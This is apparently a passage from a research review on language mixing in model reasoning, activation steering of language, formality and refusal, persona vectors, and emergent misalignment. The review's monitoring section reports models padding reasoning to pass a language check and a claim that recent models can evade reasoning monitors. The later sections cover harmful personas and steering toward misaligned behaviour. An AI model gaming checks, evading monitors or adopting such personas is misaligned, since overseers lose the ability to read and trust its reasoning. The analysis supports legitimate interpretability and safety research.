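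The researchers then trained a probe to predict from the model's activations whether a switch would help. During generation, the probe blocked switches it classified as harmful and forced those it classified as beneficial. This raised accuracy by 1.62 percentage points on MATH500 and 2.92 on Gaokao Cloze, averaged over five random divisions of the problems. The test portion of Gaokao Cloze had only about 24 problems, so the gain there is less than one problem per test. If the gains are real, the activations contain some information about when switching helps, but the model's own switching does not make full use of it.

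The best evidence on how mixing spreads comes from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that Li and colleagues tested at several points during reinforcement learning. They gave it English problems:

| Training step | Answers that mix languages | Average score, mixed | Average score, one language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0% | 0.438 | 0.281 |
| 400 | 65.6% | 0.524 | 0.386 |
| 600 | 57.8% | 0.662 | 0.407 |
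| 800 | 73.4% | 0.681 | 0.441 |
| 1,200 | 85.9% | 0.555 | 0.611 |
| 1,800 | 100.0% | 0.688 | – |

Mixed answers scored higher at first, so the training method would have reinforced them, as in the invented example. Single-language answers scored higher at step 1,200 but had disappeared by step 1,800. The percentages suggest a sample of 64 answers per step, so only nine would have been single-language at step 1,200, and the reversal may be noise. Once every sampled answer mixes languages, the method has no single-language answers to compare them with, so mixing can persist even if it no longer helps.

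In these results, language mixing looks more like a by-product of the reward than a deliberate strategy. The reward favoured a general tendency to mix languages, and the model did so largely regardless of whether mixing helped or hurt on a particular problem.

### What happens as problems get harder

*Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (Shafique and Marchisio, August 2026) tested eight models on mathematics problems in eight languages and at four levels, from school exercises to olympiad problems. Each prompt told the model to think and answer in the language of the question.

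They describe four patterns. Phi-4-mini-reasoning kept to English on English problems at every level, although its accuracy fell from 94 to 14 percent. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking never reasoned in Arabic on Arabic problems, even the easiest. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model that learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, drifted gradually away from Russian, with the share of reasoning in Russian falling from 97.1 to 86.7 percent between the lowest and highest levels. In several other languages it collapsed between the first level and the second:

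| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Reasoning in the requested language | Answers in the requested language | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 97.9% → 1.6% | 98.1% → 0.5% | 47.5% → 50.9% |
| Swahili | 89.9% → 1.9% | 85.3% → 1.6% | 4.5% → 35.7% |

Shafique and Marchisio suggest that the model may solve more of the harder problems because it moves to a language it reasons in better. The rise in Swahili supports this explanation, but it could also come from differences between the problems at the two levels. An easy problem can be a story about ducks and eggs, which a model with poor Swahili may misread, while a harder one may consist mostly of formulas. Giving the model the same problems while fixing the language it reasons in would distinguish between these explanations.

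The collapse does show that an explicit instruction can stop working. The model followed the instruction to use Bengali almost perfectly on easy problems, so it understood the instruction and could write Bengali. The same instruction had almost no effect on harder problems. The cause may be the difficulty itself, longer reasoning, or a smaller share of Bengali text in the prompt.

Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking had no such collapse. Even at the hardest level, at least 90 percent of its answers were in the requested language for each of the eight languages. But for Arabic, Bengali, French, Swahili and Telugu, it often reasoned in English or Chinese from the easiest level onward. It avoided a collapse partly because it often didn't follow the instruction to reason in the requested language, even on the easiest problems.

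Reasoning and answer can therefore have different output modes within one response. The language of the answer can also change while the language of the reasoning does not. OLMo 3 7B Think rarely reasoned in Chinese on Chinese problems at any level, but the share of its answers in Chinese fell from 77.6 percent at the lowest level to 13.9 percent at the next. *HealMed* (2026) found that the visible chains of thought of a medical model, HuatuoGPT-o1-72B, were mainly in Chinese for all 15 Chinese questions but mainly in English for all seven Thai questions.

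Letting a model reason in whatever language it prefers does not ensure that it answers in the requested one. Shafique and Marchisio let DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B choose its reasoning language. For six of the eight languages, fewer than 90 percent of its answers at the highest difficulty level were in the requested language. The same was true of six languages when they prescribed the reasoning language. Average accuracy was 35.3 percent, compared with 36.5 percent when the language was prescribed. Lifting the restriction may have changed little because the model was already ignoring it on the harder problems.

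Small changes to a model's weights can affect its reasoning language more than its accuracy. Shafique and Marchisio stored weights at lower precision, a common way to save memory. With one method, OLMo reasoned in Chinese on 44.2 percent of Chinese problems, up from 11.3 percent, while its accuracy fell from 54.0 to 49.3 percent. With another, the share of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's reasoning that was in Russian fell from 88.9 to 63.5 percent, while its accuracy rose from 37.6 to 40.2 percent. Neither method targets language, so the choice between languages was probably close in these cases.

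The first words of the reasoning may strongly influence that choice. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) reports that models sometimes ignored an instruction to reason in a particular language, but reliably kept to that language when the researchers started the reasoning with a phrase in it. This suggests that models fail mainly at selecting the language, and that their own earlier text then helps them stay in it. It would also explain how the language of nearly all the reasoning can change between two levels, which would be unlikely if each token carried a small, independent risk of a switch.

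### Reading mixed-language reasoning to check a model

A switch that helps a model solve a problem can still be a fault for someone who reads the reasoning to check the model's behaviour. Developers now check reasoning on a large scale, mostly by having other models read it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex* system card, from February 2026, describes a system that monitors all internal use of its coding agent Codex through standard tools. The system reviews activity only after it has happened, so it can reveal a problem but not prevent it.

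*The unintelligibility is ours*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, also quotes figures on language mixing from the same system card. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that 0.55 percent of GPT-5.3-Codex's reasoning tokens were in a non-Latin script, compared with 0.016 percent for GPT-5. GPT-5.3-Codex's rate is about 11 tokens in a 2,000-token chain of thought, though they may not be evenly spread. The foreign words often fitted the meaning of the surrounding English sentence, so a monitor that can read both languages could probably follow them, but a person who reads only English would need a translation.

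Apollo also found that such words were more common when the reasoning had degenerated into repetitive loops, so a switch can be a useful warning sign even if the foreign word is easy to translate. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) gives a chain of thought a legibility score of 0 if it leaves the language of the prompt. It argues that a monitor should flag any unexpected switch, but concedes that the rule may fail for translation tasks or for models that normally reason in another language. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking would score 0 on every Arabic problem because it reasons in English, even though that reasoning is readable. The warning is also of little use for a model like QwQ-32B-Preview, which switched on most Chinese problems.

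Reasoning can be hard to follow even when it stays in one language. Participants in the LessWrong discussion cite a phrase from OpenAI's o3 made up entirely of English words, "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". Some think that rewarding only final answers lets the meanings of words drift unless developers intervene. Others point out that most other models reason in fairly ordinary English, and attribute o3's style to its particular training. Developers seldom disclose how much they train on the reasoning itself, so readers can't tell from a finished model's readable output which explanation is right.

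This uncertainty also affects how much a consistency reward helps a monitor. The reward can make reasoning readable, but it acts directly on the text the monitor relies on. The models that inserted words just to pass a language check satisfied the reward without making their reasoning clearer. Readable reasoning may also omit what led to the answer. *Same Answer, Different Reasons* (2026) reports that, in all 21 language pairs tested, a model could give the same correct answer in both languages but show different steps, or the same steps in a different order. A reviewer who checks only the English reasoning could miss a step that appears only in the Korean version.

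The newest models raise bigger concerns than the language they reason in. In September 2026, OpenAI reported in its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra that models of this class could evade monitors of their reasoning when instructed to, and that it had seen no evidence of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text.

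## Testing whether register and behaviour share the mechanism of language

Korean verbs have different endings in a note to a friend and in a letter to a customer, so a model that writes Korean has to choose a level of formality as well as a language. It also has to choose how long to make the answer and whether to help with the request. Refusing is a behaviour more than an output mode, because a refusal and an answer have different content. But researchers steer refusal, length and formality with the same methods they use for language, so they can test whether the model controls them in the same way it controls language.

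### What "the same mechanism" could mean

Two properties share a mechanism in the strict sense if the same neurons, attention heads or directions control both, so that damaging those components would disturb both. They share a mechanism in a looser sense if each has its own components but these do similar work. For instance, the model might infer language and formality from the prompt, represent each in the residual stream and turn them into words in the last layers. Damaging the components for one property would then leave the other intact, though a discovery about how one fails might still apply to the other.

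Being able to steer both properties does not show that they share a mechanism, even in the looser sense. Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, steered the emotional tone of a Llama 3 model by adding differences between average activations. In ratings from 190 people, moderate steering strengthened the intended emotion and left the text comprehensible. The same technique works for language, formality and length, and could work for almost anything a model represents as a direction.

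Psychologists have studied a similar question in bilingual speakers. *Are similar control processes implemented during single and dual language production?* (Declerck, Ivanova and colleagues, 2020) compared switching between formal and informal French with switching between French and English. The drops in performance from the two kinds of switch were correlated, which suggests some shared control. But more time to prepare reduced only the drop from switching languages, so the control processes cannot be entirely identical.

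For language models, there are at least five tests:

| Test | If the properties share components | If separate components work alike |
|---|---|---|
| Angle between their directions | Far from a right angle | Close to a right angle |
| Best layer for steering | The same | Possibly different |
| Steering both at once | Each changes the other's effect | The effects add up |
| Cues in the prompt | One cue shifts both | Each has its own cues, weighed in a similar way |
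| Training one of them | The other changes too | The other stays the same |

### Directions at right angles

Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, provide evidence for the first three tests from two Llama 3.1 models and two Qwen 2.5 models. They computed a direction from English to each of nine other languages, as well as a direction for refusal and another for conciseness. Each direction is the difference between the average residual streams for two sets of prompts, taken at the end of the prompt. For conciseness, the two sets differed only in whether they included a request such as "Be concise".

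The cosine of the angle between two directions $u$ and $v$ is

$$\cos\theta = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}$$

which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles (orthogonal). The average language direction was close to orthogonal to the refusal direction throughout all four models, and refusal was close to orthogonal to conciseness. Language and conciseness had a slightly positive cosine in the late layers, especially for languages whose text takes more tokens. Kang and colleagues suspect that this partly reflects the length of the text.

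These results rule out a single direction that controls both language and refusal. They are weak evidence for any stronger claim, because most pairs of directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly orthogonal. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) shows that the cosine between random directions in $m$ dimensions has a mean of 0 and a variance of $1/m$. The residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 dimensions, so the standard deviation is 1/64, or about 0.016, and about 99.7 percent of random pairs have a cosine within ±0.047. For vectors with about as many dimensions as those of Llama 3.1 70B, *Layerwise Recall and the Geometry of Interwoven Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) gives a 99.9 percent range of ±0.036. Language has a near-zero cosine with refusal, but we would expect the same with almost any unrelated property, such as whether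 a text mentions dogs.

Orthogonal directions can also act on the same neuron. Suppose that the orthogonal unit vectors $u$ and $v$ represent language and refusal, and that a neuron's input is the dot product of the residual stream with $(u+v)/\sqrt{2}$. This vector has a cosine of 0.71 with both $u$ and $v$, so steering along either one changes the neuron's input by 0.71 times the steering strength. A model could have thousands of such neurons, and the cosine between $u$ and $v$ would still be zero.

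The ordinary cosine may even be the wrong measure. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) builds on a theory in which two concepts that can change independently have approximately orthogonal directions, but only under a suitable inner product, which gives some parts of the space more weight than others. In two dimensions, for example, the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are orthogonal. If differences in the first coordinate count four times as much, their cosine becomes

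$$\frac{4 \cdot 1 \cdot 1 + 1 \cdot (-1)}{\sqrt{4+1}\,\sqrt{4+1}} = \frac{3}{5} = 0.6$$

A high cosine also needs a baseline. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) found that two random text activations in the middle layers of one model had an average cosine of 0.75, because all the model's activations lie in a narrow cone. Subtracting one average activation from another removes much of the component they share. The study also divides its cosines by the spread of a baseline and checks whether each vector stays the same when computed from a random half of the data. Both steps would help show whether the slight overlap between language and conciseness is real.

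The natural baseline for the cosine between two language directions is 0.5, because Kang and colleagues measured every direction from English. If English and two other languages are equally far apart, their averages form an equilateral triangle, and the angle at English is 60 degrees, which has a cosine of 0.5. In the early layers, the cosines ranged from about 0.6 to 1.0, so the directions' shared starting point does not fully explain their similarity. The directions diverge in later layers, which fits the evidence that the last layers convert a shared representation into a particular language.

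### Different best layers

Kang and colleagues steered language at an earlier layer than the two behaviours:

| Model | Layer for language | Layer for refusal and conciseness |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6 | 14 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16 | 36 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 10 | 22 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 12 | 28 |

The agreement between the models is limited evidence because Kang and colleagues tested only four layers in each model and then chose the same relative positions for all of them, about a fifth of the way through the network for language and a little under half for the behaviours. In Qwen 2.5 32B, both behaviours did slightly better at layer 44 than at layer 28. *CLaS-Bench* identified layer 20 as the better choice for language in Llama 3.1 8B. A different set of layers and strengths might therefore have reversed the order.

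Even a reliable difference would not separate the mechanisms, because a change made at layer 6 carries over to layer 14 and beyond. The late layers are more informative. In every model and at every steering strength, language steering scored close to zero at the latest layer tested, perhaps because too few layers remained to turn the change into fluent text.

### Steering two properties at once

Kang and colleagues then added the vectors together, each at its own layer. In all four models, steering language and refusal together scored higher on average than a prompt asking for the same combination. Steering language and conciseness generally scored lower than prompting, while steering all three scored higher. However, prompting is a weaker baseline whenever refusal is involved, because models readily follow a request to be brief but often refuse even when the prompt tells them not to.

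Comparing combined language and refusal steering with language steering alone is a better test of interference. In Qwen 2.5 32B, adding refusal steering lowered the score only for German and Russian, the languages whose directions had the highest late-layer cosine similarity with the refusal direction. Kang and colleagues treat this as preliminary evidence that orthogonal vectors combine better.

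This comparison is complicated because the score is a harmonic mean of several measures, and the score for combined steering includes one more measure than the score for language steering alone. If 95 percent of answers are in the right language and relevance is 90 percent, the score is 92. If the second behaviour then reaches 70 percent, the score falls to 84, although the share of answers in the right language has not changed. That share would be a cleaner measure of whether refusal steering disturbs language.

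A much larger test found that combining vectors at fixed strengths often works poorly. Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*, paired nine languages with 14 behaviour directions, including formal and informal style, in nine models. They steered at every layer, either at a constant strength or with a small trained "gate" that sets the strength for each token:

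$$\alpha_\ell = w_\ell \cdot h_\ell + b_\ell$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the stream at layer $\ell$, and training adjusts only $w_\ell$ and $b_\ell$. The steering direction stays fixed. A gate can thus steer strongly when the stream lacks the desired property and weakly when the property is already there. The average scores were:

| Method | Score for language and behaviour together |
|---|---|
| Constant strengths | 49.6 |
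| Gates trained separately | 64.8 |
| Prompting | 72.4 |
| Second gate trained with the first fixed | 78.3 |
| Gates trained together | 82.5 |

Gates trained separately and used together scored 17.7 points lower than gates trained jointly. If the effects added up, the scores should have been about the same. Some of the gap may come from the joint gates' additional training on examples that show both properties, but the two interventions probably also affect each other.

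The directions in this study also had low cosines, so the interaction cannot come mainly from overlap between the vectors. The study also measured the ratio of the combined change's length to the sum of the two separate lengths. Two orthogonal changes would give $\sqrt{2}/2$, or 0.71, if they were equal in size, and more if they were unequal. In Llama 3.1 8B, the ratio was 0.74 with constant strengths and 0.79 with jointly trained gates, so the vectors hardly cancel each other out. Most of the interaction must therefore arise when later layers process the changed stream.

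Some of the poor performance at constant strengths comes from general damage to the model. In two Llama models, average accuracy on knowledge and reasoning tests fell from 70.7 to 62.3 percent with one constant-strength vector and to 41.6 percent with two. It was 63.9 percent with jointly trained gates. A model that has lost much of its knowledge may write worse in any language, whether or not language and behaviour share components.

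With constant strengths, pairs with English as the target scored 70.6, compared with an average of about 47 for the other eight languages. With prompting, English and the other languages scored almost the same. The gap with constant strengths could be another sign that models return to English easily, as Srivastav found with the language axis. It could also arise because Gurgurov and colleagues computed all the behaviour directions from English text, so the directions may fit English best.

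The English behaviour directions nevertheless worked in the other languages. The jointly trained gates also worked in languages they were not trained on, including Chinese, Hindi and Czech. These models' representations of formality and humour are therefore at least partly independent of language.

### How much interference is normal

To conclude that language and another property share components, we would need to know how much two unrelated properties interfere with each other. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) give an indication in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*. They computed vectors for 36 writing styles, such as sarcasm, rhyme and short sentences, in Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Formal and informal tone were among the easiest to steer. But when they steered two styles at once, each appeared less clearly than when steered alone. The average loss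 ranged from 15.7 to 40.1 points on a 100-point scale, depending on the model and the method of combining styles.

One of Subbiah and colleagues' methods removes any overlap between the two vectors when both belong at the same layer. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) give a reason to expect this to help in *Superposition Without Interference?*, where they derive an upper limit on interference between features from how much the features overlap. But it helped little in Subbiah and colleagues' experiment. Style scores still fell by 28.5 points in Qwen and 15.7 in Llama, and coherence scores were only 37 and 56 out of 100. Steering at different layers had similar problems. Orthogonal vectors therefore don't guarantee that two effects will combine, which weakens the link Kang and colleagues propose between orthogonality and combining effects.

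Adding two orthogonal vectors of equal length at full strength moves the stream about 1.4 times as far as adding one, which may be enough to make the text incoherent. Other methods in the study avoid this by averaging the vectors. The average of $n$ vectors includes only $1/n$ of each, so going from two styles to four halves the strength of every style. This would explain why the averaged combinations stayed coherent while the styles faded. With four styles, most methods produced no sign of them in realistic writing tasks.

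Some loss is therefore normal when researchers steer any two properties at once. Interference would count as evidence of a shared mechanism only if language and formality disturbed each other more than, say, language and rhyme do at the same total steering strength. None of these studies makes that comparison.

### Slang across languages

The evidence so far comes mainly from steering. Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein (2026), in *A Universal Vibe?*, used SAEs for Gemma 2 9B to look for the components that represent informal register. Their data consist of 8,621 uses of words that have both a literal and a slang sense. In English, "fire" can mean a blaze or, as in "That movie was straight fire", something excellent. They chose similar words in Hebrew and Russian. Because the same words appear in both senses, a feature that responds only to the word itself cannot separate slang from literal use.

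For each feature, Kialy and colleagues calculated the share of slang tokens on which it was active and subtracted the same share for literal tokens. At layer 20, one feature was active on 59.9 percent of slang tokens and 7.8 percent of literal tokens in English, 24.0 and 2.8 percent in Hebrew, and 28.8 and 1.3 percent in Russian. They then listed the 100 features with the largest differences in each language. Nine features appeared on all three lists at layer 9, and ten did at layer 20.

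If each list were a random draw from the SAE's 131,072 features, the expected number would be close to zero:

$$131{,}072 \times \left(\frac{100}{131{,}072}\right)^3 \approx 0.00006$$

That baseline is too low, because some features are active far more often than others and could reach several lists for that reason alone. Kialy and colleagues therefore shuffled the slang and literal labels 10,000 times and repeated the count, which gave an average of 0.74 shared features and a maximum of 7. The real overlap is clearly greater than chance, but it is small. At each layer, about 84 percent of the 250 different features across the three lists appear on only one list.

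Controlling for the word does not fully control for meaning. As slang, "fire" and "sick" usually express enthusiasm, which their literal senses do not. The shared features could therefore partly represent approval or emotion. Kialy and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that register and meaning cannot be fully separated, because people express register partly by what they choose to say.

### Steering informality in languages the study had not used

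Kialy and colleagues averaged the vectors of the ten shared features at layer 20 and added the result to the residual stream while the model completed sentences such as "In my opinion, the movie was...". They did this in English, Hebrew and Russian, as well as six languages they had not used to find the features: German, Japanese, Hindi, Thai, Georgian and Amharic. GPT-4o-mini rated the formality of each completion from 0 to 1.

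In all nine languages, formality fell as the steering strength rose, with correlations from −0.33 in Georgian to −0.51 in Japanese. Across the six new languages, the average formality rating dropped from 0.548 at the most formal setting to 0.245 at the most informal. Vectors made from random features had almost no effect when tested in English and German. GPT-4o-mini's ratings agreed well with people's in English and German but only moderately in Hebrew and Russian. Kialy and colleagues did not make this comparison for the other five languages.

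The completions often used the language's own slang. At the informal settings, the model completed the sentence about the movie with "so good" in English, a word for "awesome" in Russian and a phrase meaning "really fun" in Hebrew. The steering vector thus seems to push the output towards informality in general, while the rest of the network selects the informal words in the current language.

Unlike language features, the shared slang features are not tied to one language, so informality resembles a meaning such as "hot" more than it resembles a language. A model can apparently combine these features with whichever language it is writing. Its choice of slang words therefore depends on its choice of language, though it does not necessarily choose the language earlier in time or in the network. The many slang features specific to a single language may help turn the general push towards informality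 into particular words.

The layer evidence fits this account only loosely. Steering at layer 9 affected formality somewhat more than steering at layer 20, with correlations of about −0.63 in the three original languages. At layer 31 of 42, few features were active often enough on the slang words to analyse, whereas Chou and colleagues got their best language steering in the same family of models at layers 29 to 36. But Kialy and colleagues looked at positions where the model was processing a slang word. By the late layers, the model is already predicting the next word, which is almost always in the same language but may not be slang.

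### Informality that brings English with it

About 10 percent of the completions in the steering experiment left the intended language, mostly for English, and these switches were more common at informal settings than at formal ones. Over 95 percent of completions stayed in the intended language for each of Hebrew, Russian and Japanese, and over 80 percent did for each of the other languages. The total includes completions generated without steering, so some of the switches may be unrelated to it, but that would not explain why they were more common at informal settings.

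The words that the features promote suggest a reason. To find these words, Kialy and colleagues multiplied the feature vectors by the output embeddings, as the logit lens does with the residual stream. About half the shared features promoted recognisably informal words, including "dudes", "vibes" and "swag". Features that distinguished slang in Hebrew and Russian but not in English also promoted English words such as "crazy" and "gonna". Steering along these features therefore directly raises the scores of English slang, whatever language the model is writing.

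On this account, register affects language because the register vector happens to make English tokens more likely, and the model need not have a shared mechanism that controls both. Removing the vector's component along the language axis would be a good test. If the edited vector still changed formality but no longer caused switches to English, the two effects would be separable. If it no longer changed formality either, informality and English would be more deeply connected in this model.

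None of these studies ran the reverse experiment of steering a casual Thai answer into German and measuring whether it stayed casual. There is also little evidence on how cues in the prompt affect register. Kialy and colleagues included openings that were already informal, such as "Yo, that party was...", and steering could still make the continuation more formal or more casual. But they did not test conflicting cues for register, as *OLA* did for language. Testing formal questions that end in a slang word would show whether the last word influences register as it influences language. Varying the language of that word as well would show whether one cue can shift both.

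### Refusal training that changes the language

In the last test, *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) trained two Llama models to refuse harmful requests in 12 European languages and recorded the language of the answers. The researchers started from versions that other developers had modified to stop refusing, and used DPO with a refusal as the preferred answer and a compliant answer as the rejected one.

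Training on English examples alone lowered the 8B model's average share of answers in the language of the request from 91.4 to 68.8 percent. German fell from 88.1 to 44.6 percent and Slovak from 73.8 to 23.4, while Spanish and Portuguese remained above 99 percent. This looks like the effect Marchisio and colleagues found when they tuned Command R on English examples, but English data cannot be the whole explanation. Training on all 12 languages in equal amounts lowered the average just as far, to 68.4 percent:

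| Language of the request | Before training | English examples only | All 12 languages | All except English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 97.9% | 95.1% | 22.3% | 77.0% |
| German | 88.1% | 44.6% | 56.9% | 28.6% |
| Slovak | 73.8% | 23.4% | 62.5% | 66.6% |
| Spanish | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.1% | 98.4% |

Stranger still, after training on German examples alone, the model answered only 17.0 percent of German requests in German, compared with 67.9 percent after training on Italian alone. The preferred and rejected answers in each pair were in the same language, so the training never directly rewarded switching languages.

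One possible explanation is that the training made refusals more likely in general, and the refusal the 8B model was most likely to give was often in another language, probably English. The first words would then keep the rest of the refusal in that language. Something similar may happen in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, where the decision to refuse seems to determine the language too. It almost always gave the same English refusal. For every language except English, it answered in the language of the request in at most 24 percent of cases, and for German in about 1 percent.

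A fixed English phrase would produce this result even if refusal and language used separate components elsewhere in the network. This explanation would also fit Kang and colleagues' finding that the two directions are nearly orthogonal. The test prompts were all harmful requests, so most answers after training were refusals. The figures therefore do not show whether the model would also answer a harmless German question in the wrong language.

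Llama 3.1 70B, the larger model, stayed at 99 percent or higher in every language after the same English-only training, which is evidence against a necessary link. It may already have been able to refuse readily in all 12 languages, or it may have had enough capacity to learn when to refuse without affecting anything else.

The most useful control would be to train the 8B model for just as long on an unrelated preference, such as shorter answers, and then test it on both harmful and harmless requests. If the language changed in all cases, preference training in general would be the likely cause. If it changed only when the model refused, the cause would be the refusals it had learned.

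## Comparing language with personas and speaker roles

A model may choose some of its behaviours by choosing a persona, since refusing a request, writing formally and keeping answers short can all be habits of one character. Language models can write as many characters because their training text contains many. Developers then train them to write as one, a helpful AI assistant. Leaving that character by mistake would be the counterpart of language confusion, but it is harder to detect because no software can identify a persona from a single word.

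### The Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for a direction in the residual stream that tracks how close a model is to its default character. They studied Gemma 2 27B, Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They used five system prompts for each of 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost, and asked the model the same 240 questions under each prompt, which gave 1,200 answers per role. The questions, such as what the model thinks of people who take credit for others' work, invite different answers from different characters.

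Another model then judged which answers fully played the role. For each role $i$, the team averaged the residual stream over the tokens of those answers to get a role vector $r_i$. They also averaged it over 1,200 answers that the model gave as itself, which produced a default vector $a$. The Assistant Axis is the difference between the default and the average of the $n$ role vectors:

$$v = a - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i$$

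A difference like this can be computed for any two sets of answers, so the formula alone does not show that the axis matters to the model. Better evidence comes from a PCA of the role vectors that excluded the default vector. In all three models, the leading component ran from fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts to roles such as reviewer and consultant. The default vector lay 3 percent of the full range from the consultant end. On the next nine components, it lay at least 27 percent from either end. The roles therefore differ from the Assistant along the same dimension on which they differ most from one another.

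Steering along the axis changes the character the model plays. Without steering, when Qwen3-32B was assigned the role of a debugger in a system prompt and asked its name, it said it was Qwen. When steered away from the Assistant, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Stronger steering often produced mystical, theatrical prose.

### Drift along the axis, and a limit on it

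Lu and colleagues studied when models leave their default character by having other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The models under test stayed near the Assistant's end of the axis when they helped with code or writing, but moved well away from it when users described emotional troubles or questioned them about their own nature. Requests for a particular authorial voice also moved them away, while technical questions and requests for checklists or edits kept them in their default character.

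Lu and colleagues call this movement persona drift, although much of it seems to follow the latest message. A regression on that message's text alone explained 53 to 77 percent of the variance in the next answer's position on the axis, but only 10 percent of the variance in how far the position had changed since the previous answer. They conclude that the latest message matters more than the model's previous position. The 10 percent figure adds little support for this, because the change also depends on the previous message, which the regression left out. A more direct test would keep the last message fixed and vary the conversation before it, which is close to what Kim and colleagues did for language.

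Lu and colleagues assigned models a role in the first turn and asked a harmful question in the second. The further a model's first answer was from the Assistant, the more often its second was harmful (correlations of 0.39 to 0.52). But models playing demons gave more harmful answers than models playing angels, even though the two roles were about equally far from the Assistant. A model's position on the axis therefore shows that it has left its default character, but not which character it has adopted.

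To limit drift, the team set a minimum $\tau$ for the stream's position along the axis, a method they call activation capping:

$$h' = h - \min(h \cdot v - \tau,\ 0)\, v$$

Here $v$ has length 1. If $\tau$ is 10, a stream at position 7 along $v$ moves up to 10 and one at position 12 stays where it is, whereas ordinary steering would move both. The team applied this in layers 46 to 53 of Qwen3-32B and 56 to 71 of Llama 3.3 70B. On prompts that assign the model a harmful persona, the rate of harmful answers fell by nearly 60 percent, with no loss on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. These results may be slightly favourable because the team chose the layers and the minimum using the same tests.

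### Persona vectors and persona selection

The Assistant Axis measures distance from one character, while a persona vector tracks a single trait, such as a tendency to flatter. Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains the method. Researchers describe a trait in plain words, generate answers with and without the trait, and take the difference between the two groups' average activations. They can then monitor a model's position along the vector or steer the model in either direction.

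*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic, 2026) reports that Chen and colleagues found vectors for evil, flattery and a tendency to invent facts. System prompts, examples in the prompt and training data all shifted models along the same vectors, so prompting and training seem to act on a shared representation of each trait. Other researchers use the vectors to identify the traits a model has without steering. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports that when a model acted as a clinician, its unsteered traits matched expert opinion of what is desirable in 16 of 17 cases.

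To explain where such traits come from, Marks and colleagues propose that a model learning to predict text also learns to simulate the many people and characters in it. Later training picks out one character, the Assistant, and refines it. Each training example is evidence about the Assistant, and the model becomes more like whatever character would have given that answer. In this theory, the character is selected largely during training, whereas a model has to select a language again for every answer.

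In one example, Berglund and colleagues (2023) trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When prompted to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although the training had contained no demonstrations of this. Because responding in German was one of the persona's traits, selecting the persona also selected the language.

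Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant persona explains. They also point out that representations kept from pretraining may be easier to interpret than those that arise later. If so, researchers would mostly find representations that support the persona theory.

### Narrow training that brings out a harmful character

The theory offers an explanation for emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow task makes it behave harmfully in unrelated situations. Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) recounts that training on 6,000 examples of insecure code led a model to praise dictators and recommend crimes. The effect largely disappeared when the prompts presented the same code as material for a security class. A persona account predicts this difference,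 because a programmer who inserts flaws without being asked is more likely to be malicious than one who writes them for a class.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the character's representation inside OpenAI's GPT-4o. They fine-tuned the model on incorrect advice in areas such as health, law and car maintenance, and compared the activity of 2.1 million SAE features before and after. They then steered with the 1,000 most promising features and found ten that strongly controlled misalignment. Raising the most effective one, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and lowering it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. According to Marks and colleagues, this feature is also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text.

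In August 2026, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, extended the analysis to four open models. Fine-tuning on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice made 17 to 35 percent of answers to unrelated questions misaligned. Steering an aligned model with a single feature could do more:

| Model | Highest rate after fine-tuning | Highest rate from steering one feature |
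|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 35.00% | 62.08% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 27.50% | 35.00% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.92% | 24.58% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 24.58% | 16.25% |

The feature behind the 62 percent responds to requests for an "uncensored" or "evil" assistant. It was the most effective of the 29 features the team picked by hand for that model. Across all four models, only 25 of 126 hand-picked features induced misalignment. Features drawn at random from the same pool almost never did, so the effect depends on what a feature represents.

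Vetter and colleagues then searched a million web pages for text that activates these features. They found stories about villains, accounts of domination and a lot of sarcasm. Fine-tuning on these human-written pages did not reliably cause misalignment, even after light editing. The highest misalignment rate was 4.58 percent, and 32.08 percent of that model's answers were incoherent. When Gemma 3 27B was fine-tuned on new questions and answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote with the pages as inspiration, the rate reached 10.42 percent, with few incoherent answers. The rate was 3.96 percent when the questions and answers were based on random pages.

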